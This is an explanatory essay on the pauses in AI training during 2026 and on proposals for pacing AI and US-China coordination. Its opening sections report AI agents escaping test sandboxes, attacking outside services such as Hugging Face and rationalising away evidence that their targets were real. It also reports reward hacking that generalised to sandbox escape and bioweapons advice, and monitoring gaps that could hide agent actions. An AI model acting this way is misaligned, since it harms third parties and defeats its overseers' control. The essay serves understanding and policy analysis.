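OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They also broke into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

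Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

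Claude therefore had some reason to treat the systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic still blamed the models as well as the set-up. It preliminarily found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

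Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for these tests, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But a developer has to run models without those safeguards to find out what they can do, so it needs other ways to contain them. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

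### What stopped and what restarted

The companies mainly paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model on sets of practice tasks called environments.

| Work paused | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the attack came to light | A more limited service returned fairly quickly; OpenAI then reviewed each kind of work separately |
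| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | It restarted under new security rules; some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic: cyber tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; outside tests also stopped | Both were running again by 31 August |
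| Anthropic: higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August; some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Work resumed after repairs |

Neither company reported stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or withdrawing a product.

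Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic began the move in April because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Most teams had finished by early summer, before the July disclosures, so the move was not part of Anthropic's response to them.

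OpenAI's September pause followed a new failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

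Outsiders could not confirm all of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both reviewers it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified the repairs.

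### Restraint or repairs?

The developers seem to have paused mostly to fix problems. Anthropic told Axios that it had stopped work in some environments so that it could add real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. OpenAI restarted its largest training run once new safety and security rules were in place. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies also traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, because a model can earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and then cheat elsewhere.

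Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real environments in which a model had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The evidence is limited to simulations that Anthropic ran itself, but it gives a developer a practical reason to pause training and clean up its environments.

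By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent as faulty. This supports the claim that working quickly weakens safeguards, although Anthropic didn't say whether it had hurried because of competitors. The pause also shows that a developer can slow part of its work before an accident forces it to.

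OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the repairs brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Still, OpenAI launched Astra in early September, about two months after the attack. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, while Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones on average. Pauses that short were unlikely to end the United States' lead, so they don't show whether a developer would stop if that meant losing the lead.

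Legal risk may also have contributed to the pauses, though neither company gave it as a reason and no court had ordered either to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. But after learning that its agents had attacked five outside services, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend running them in the same conditions, and California sued in November despite the pause.

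OpenAI said its new measures were more than a reaction to the breach. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. That describes what OpenAI did fairly well, but it leaves open who decides what is reasonable. On 1 September OpenAI reported a test based on the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did, but less than three weeks later another research model got onto the internet.

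In the formal models, a disaster harms everyone equally, whoever causes it. These accidents hurt the companies responsible more directly, through angry victims, investigations and unreliable products. A developer therefore has its own reasons to fix such faults even in a close race, but it has less reason when the harm falls on strangers who can never trace it to the company.

### Three steps to slow the frontier

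Anthropic distinguishes between a company pacing itself, by putting safety before speed when the two conflict, and an industry slowing down together. It thinks a joint slowdown requires cooperation between companies and governments, as well as some means of verification. By the end of August, some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter calling for more coordination.

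On 12 September Dario Amodei set out a plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies.
2. Companies coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman said he agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, though critics thought these gave the evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

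An evaluator inside a company lets outsiders learn whether the company is being careful. That may be enough to persuade rivals to hold back in a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if it thought the others were doing the same. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, because the evaluator doesn't reduce what a company gives up by being careful.

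Amodei's second step could work even in a prisoner's dilemma if companies faced a penalty for breaking the agreement. No company can take this step alone, and even if they all wanted to take it, American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. This is presumably one reason Anthropic asked for a "lawful" mechanism as well as a verifiable one. A government could authorise the agreement or, more simply, set the same safety rules for everyone.

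In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for changes to California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so it has a selfish motive for supporting a rule that would impose a similar cost on its competitors. The rule would also remove the advantage a competitor gains by skipping the monitoring.

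ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself. The summer's pauses give this view some support. But a company's own judgement is most reliable when the company will suffer for its mistakes, and one company's delay does not stop another from taking a risk that affects everyone.

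Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay in which he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of vastly more capable systems, and called on researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

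### How much of a lead is enough?

In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei limits his own proposal, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

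Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and don't slow down. If American developers worked at half their usual speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, and Chinese developers would catch up after 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would take 28 months. If the gap is only four months, those times fall to 8 and 16 months. American developers could therefore slow down considerably for a year or so before losing their lead, at least on the measures that outsiders can see. They might have longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow Chinese progress too.

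Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that a lead of any size would reassure Washington. People there told Qian that tighter chip controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI development, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. For a year, evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. Qian thinks this fear is largely psychological, and that people add to it by mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

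If Qian is right, a promise to slow down once the lead is comfortable may never take effect. Anthropic's promise to delay has a similar problem because it depends on an undefined "significant lead". Amodei could reply that benchmarks miss things, such as secret models and military uses, and that a government should leave a margin for error. That is sensible, but he would need to say how large the margin should be. One way to widen a lead is to develop American AI faster, so a policy of speeding up now in order to slow down later needs to specify when the speeding up ends.

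Rivalry between states directly affects Amodei's safety proposal. He argues that American companies should slow down, but he gives fear of China as the reason to limit how far. Anthropic could gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but in the same essay he calls for slower progress at the frontier, which would limit Anthropic's own products too.

### Trump refuses to put on brakes

Trump rejected a slowdown for the same reason. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that he said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

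Three days later he signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors with six companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An auditor could do some of the work that Amodei wants evaluators to do, depending on how much access the company allows.

The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast a company may train or release models. Its main effect on incentives may come from the minimum standards due by the end of January 2027. A company that falls below a published minimum will at least find it harder to claim it is as careful as everyone else.

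### What the talks with China produced

Washington and Beijing held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House summit.

On 25 September the White House announced that the talks would continue as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits, but neither mentioned slowing down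 in its announcement.

In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Trump separately announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of these or of when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

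It isn't clear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting or the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange. VOA found no written statement that included the agreement on military AI, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

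Even Bessent's description leaves the scope uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second might allow a drone to choose and attack a single vehicle, which Anthropic's red line forbids. Still, the administration discussed human control with its main rival nine months after punishing Anthropic for trying to write a form of it into a contract. A limit that also binds China puts the Pentagon at less of a disadvantage than one that binds only the United States, and it doesn't require the government to accept a supplier's authority.

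Trump's change of tone is harder to explain by rivalry, which had not eased. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent also said American developers had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. The domestic situation had changed more. Technology outages had led Trump to replace his cyber director. His party had also just lost both chambers of Congress in elections where voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres.

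### What if one side cheats?

Trump and Amodei both worry that the other side would keep going. If the United States slowed down and China secretly didn't, the United States would give up part of its lead for nothing. Chinese leaders have the same reason to distrust Washington. An agreement without verification therefore helps the side more willing to break it.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, however. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side got 3 if both took care, 4 if it alone cut safety and 2 if both did. Suppose the other side detects cheating with probability *q*, early enough to start racing too, so that a detected cheat gets 2. Cheating is then worth

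4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*.

This is less than 3 if *q* is more than one half, so a slightly better than even chance of detection would deter cheating. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 4, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage therefore need much stricter verification than people who expect a modest one.

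The chance of detecting a violation depends on what the agreement limits. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so a very big one would be hard to hide. But a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Inspectors could find out more, though both governments would worry about spying. Better training methods might let a developer make progress with less computing power, which would weaken any limit based on chips.

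A promise that every model will meet a safety standard is even harder to verify. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal system, but they couldn't say whether the company had made all its repairs. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults that led to its breaches. A government would know even less about a rival's secret military project.

More limited agreements can avoid some of these problems if they cover things that both sides want anyway. Sharing test methods makes each side's models safer and requires little sacrifice, provided that neither reveals secrets about how to build or attack them. Agreements to keep weapons under human control are more difficult, because a country can secretly change its software and may gain speed by doing so. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. He thought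 that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The incident channel is easier for both sides to honour because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to find that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might have spent that week believing that the American government had attacked them.
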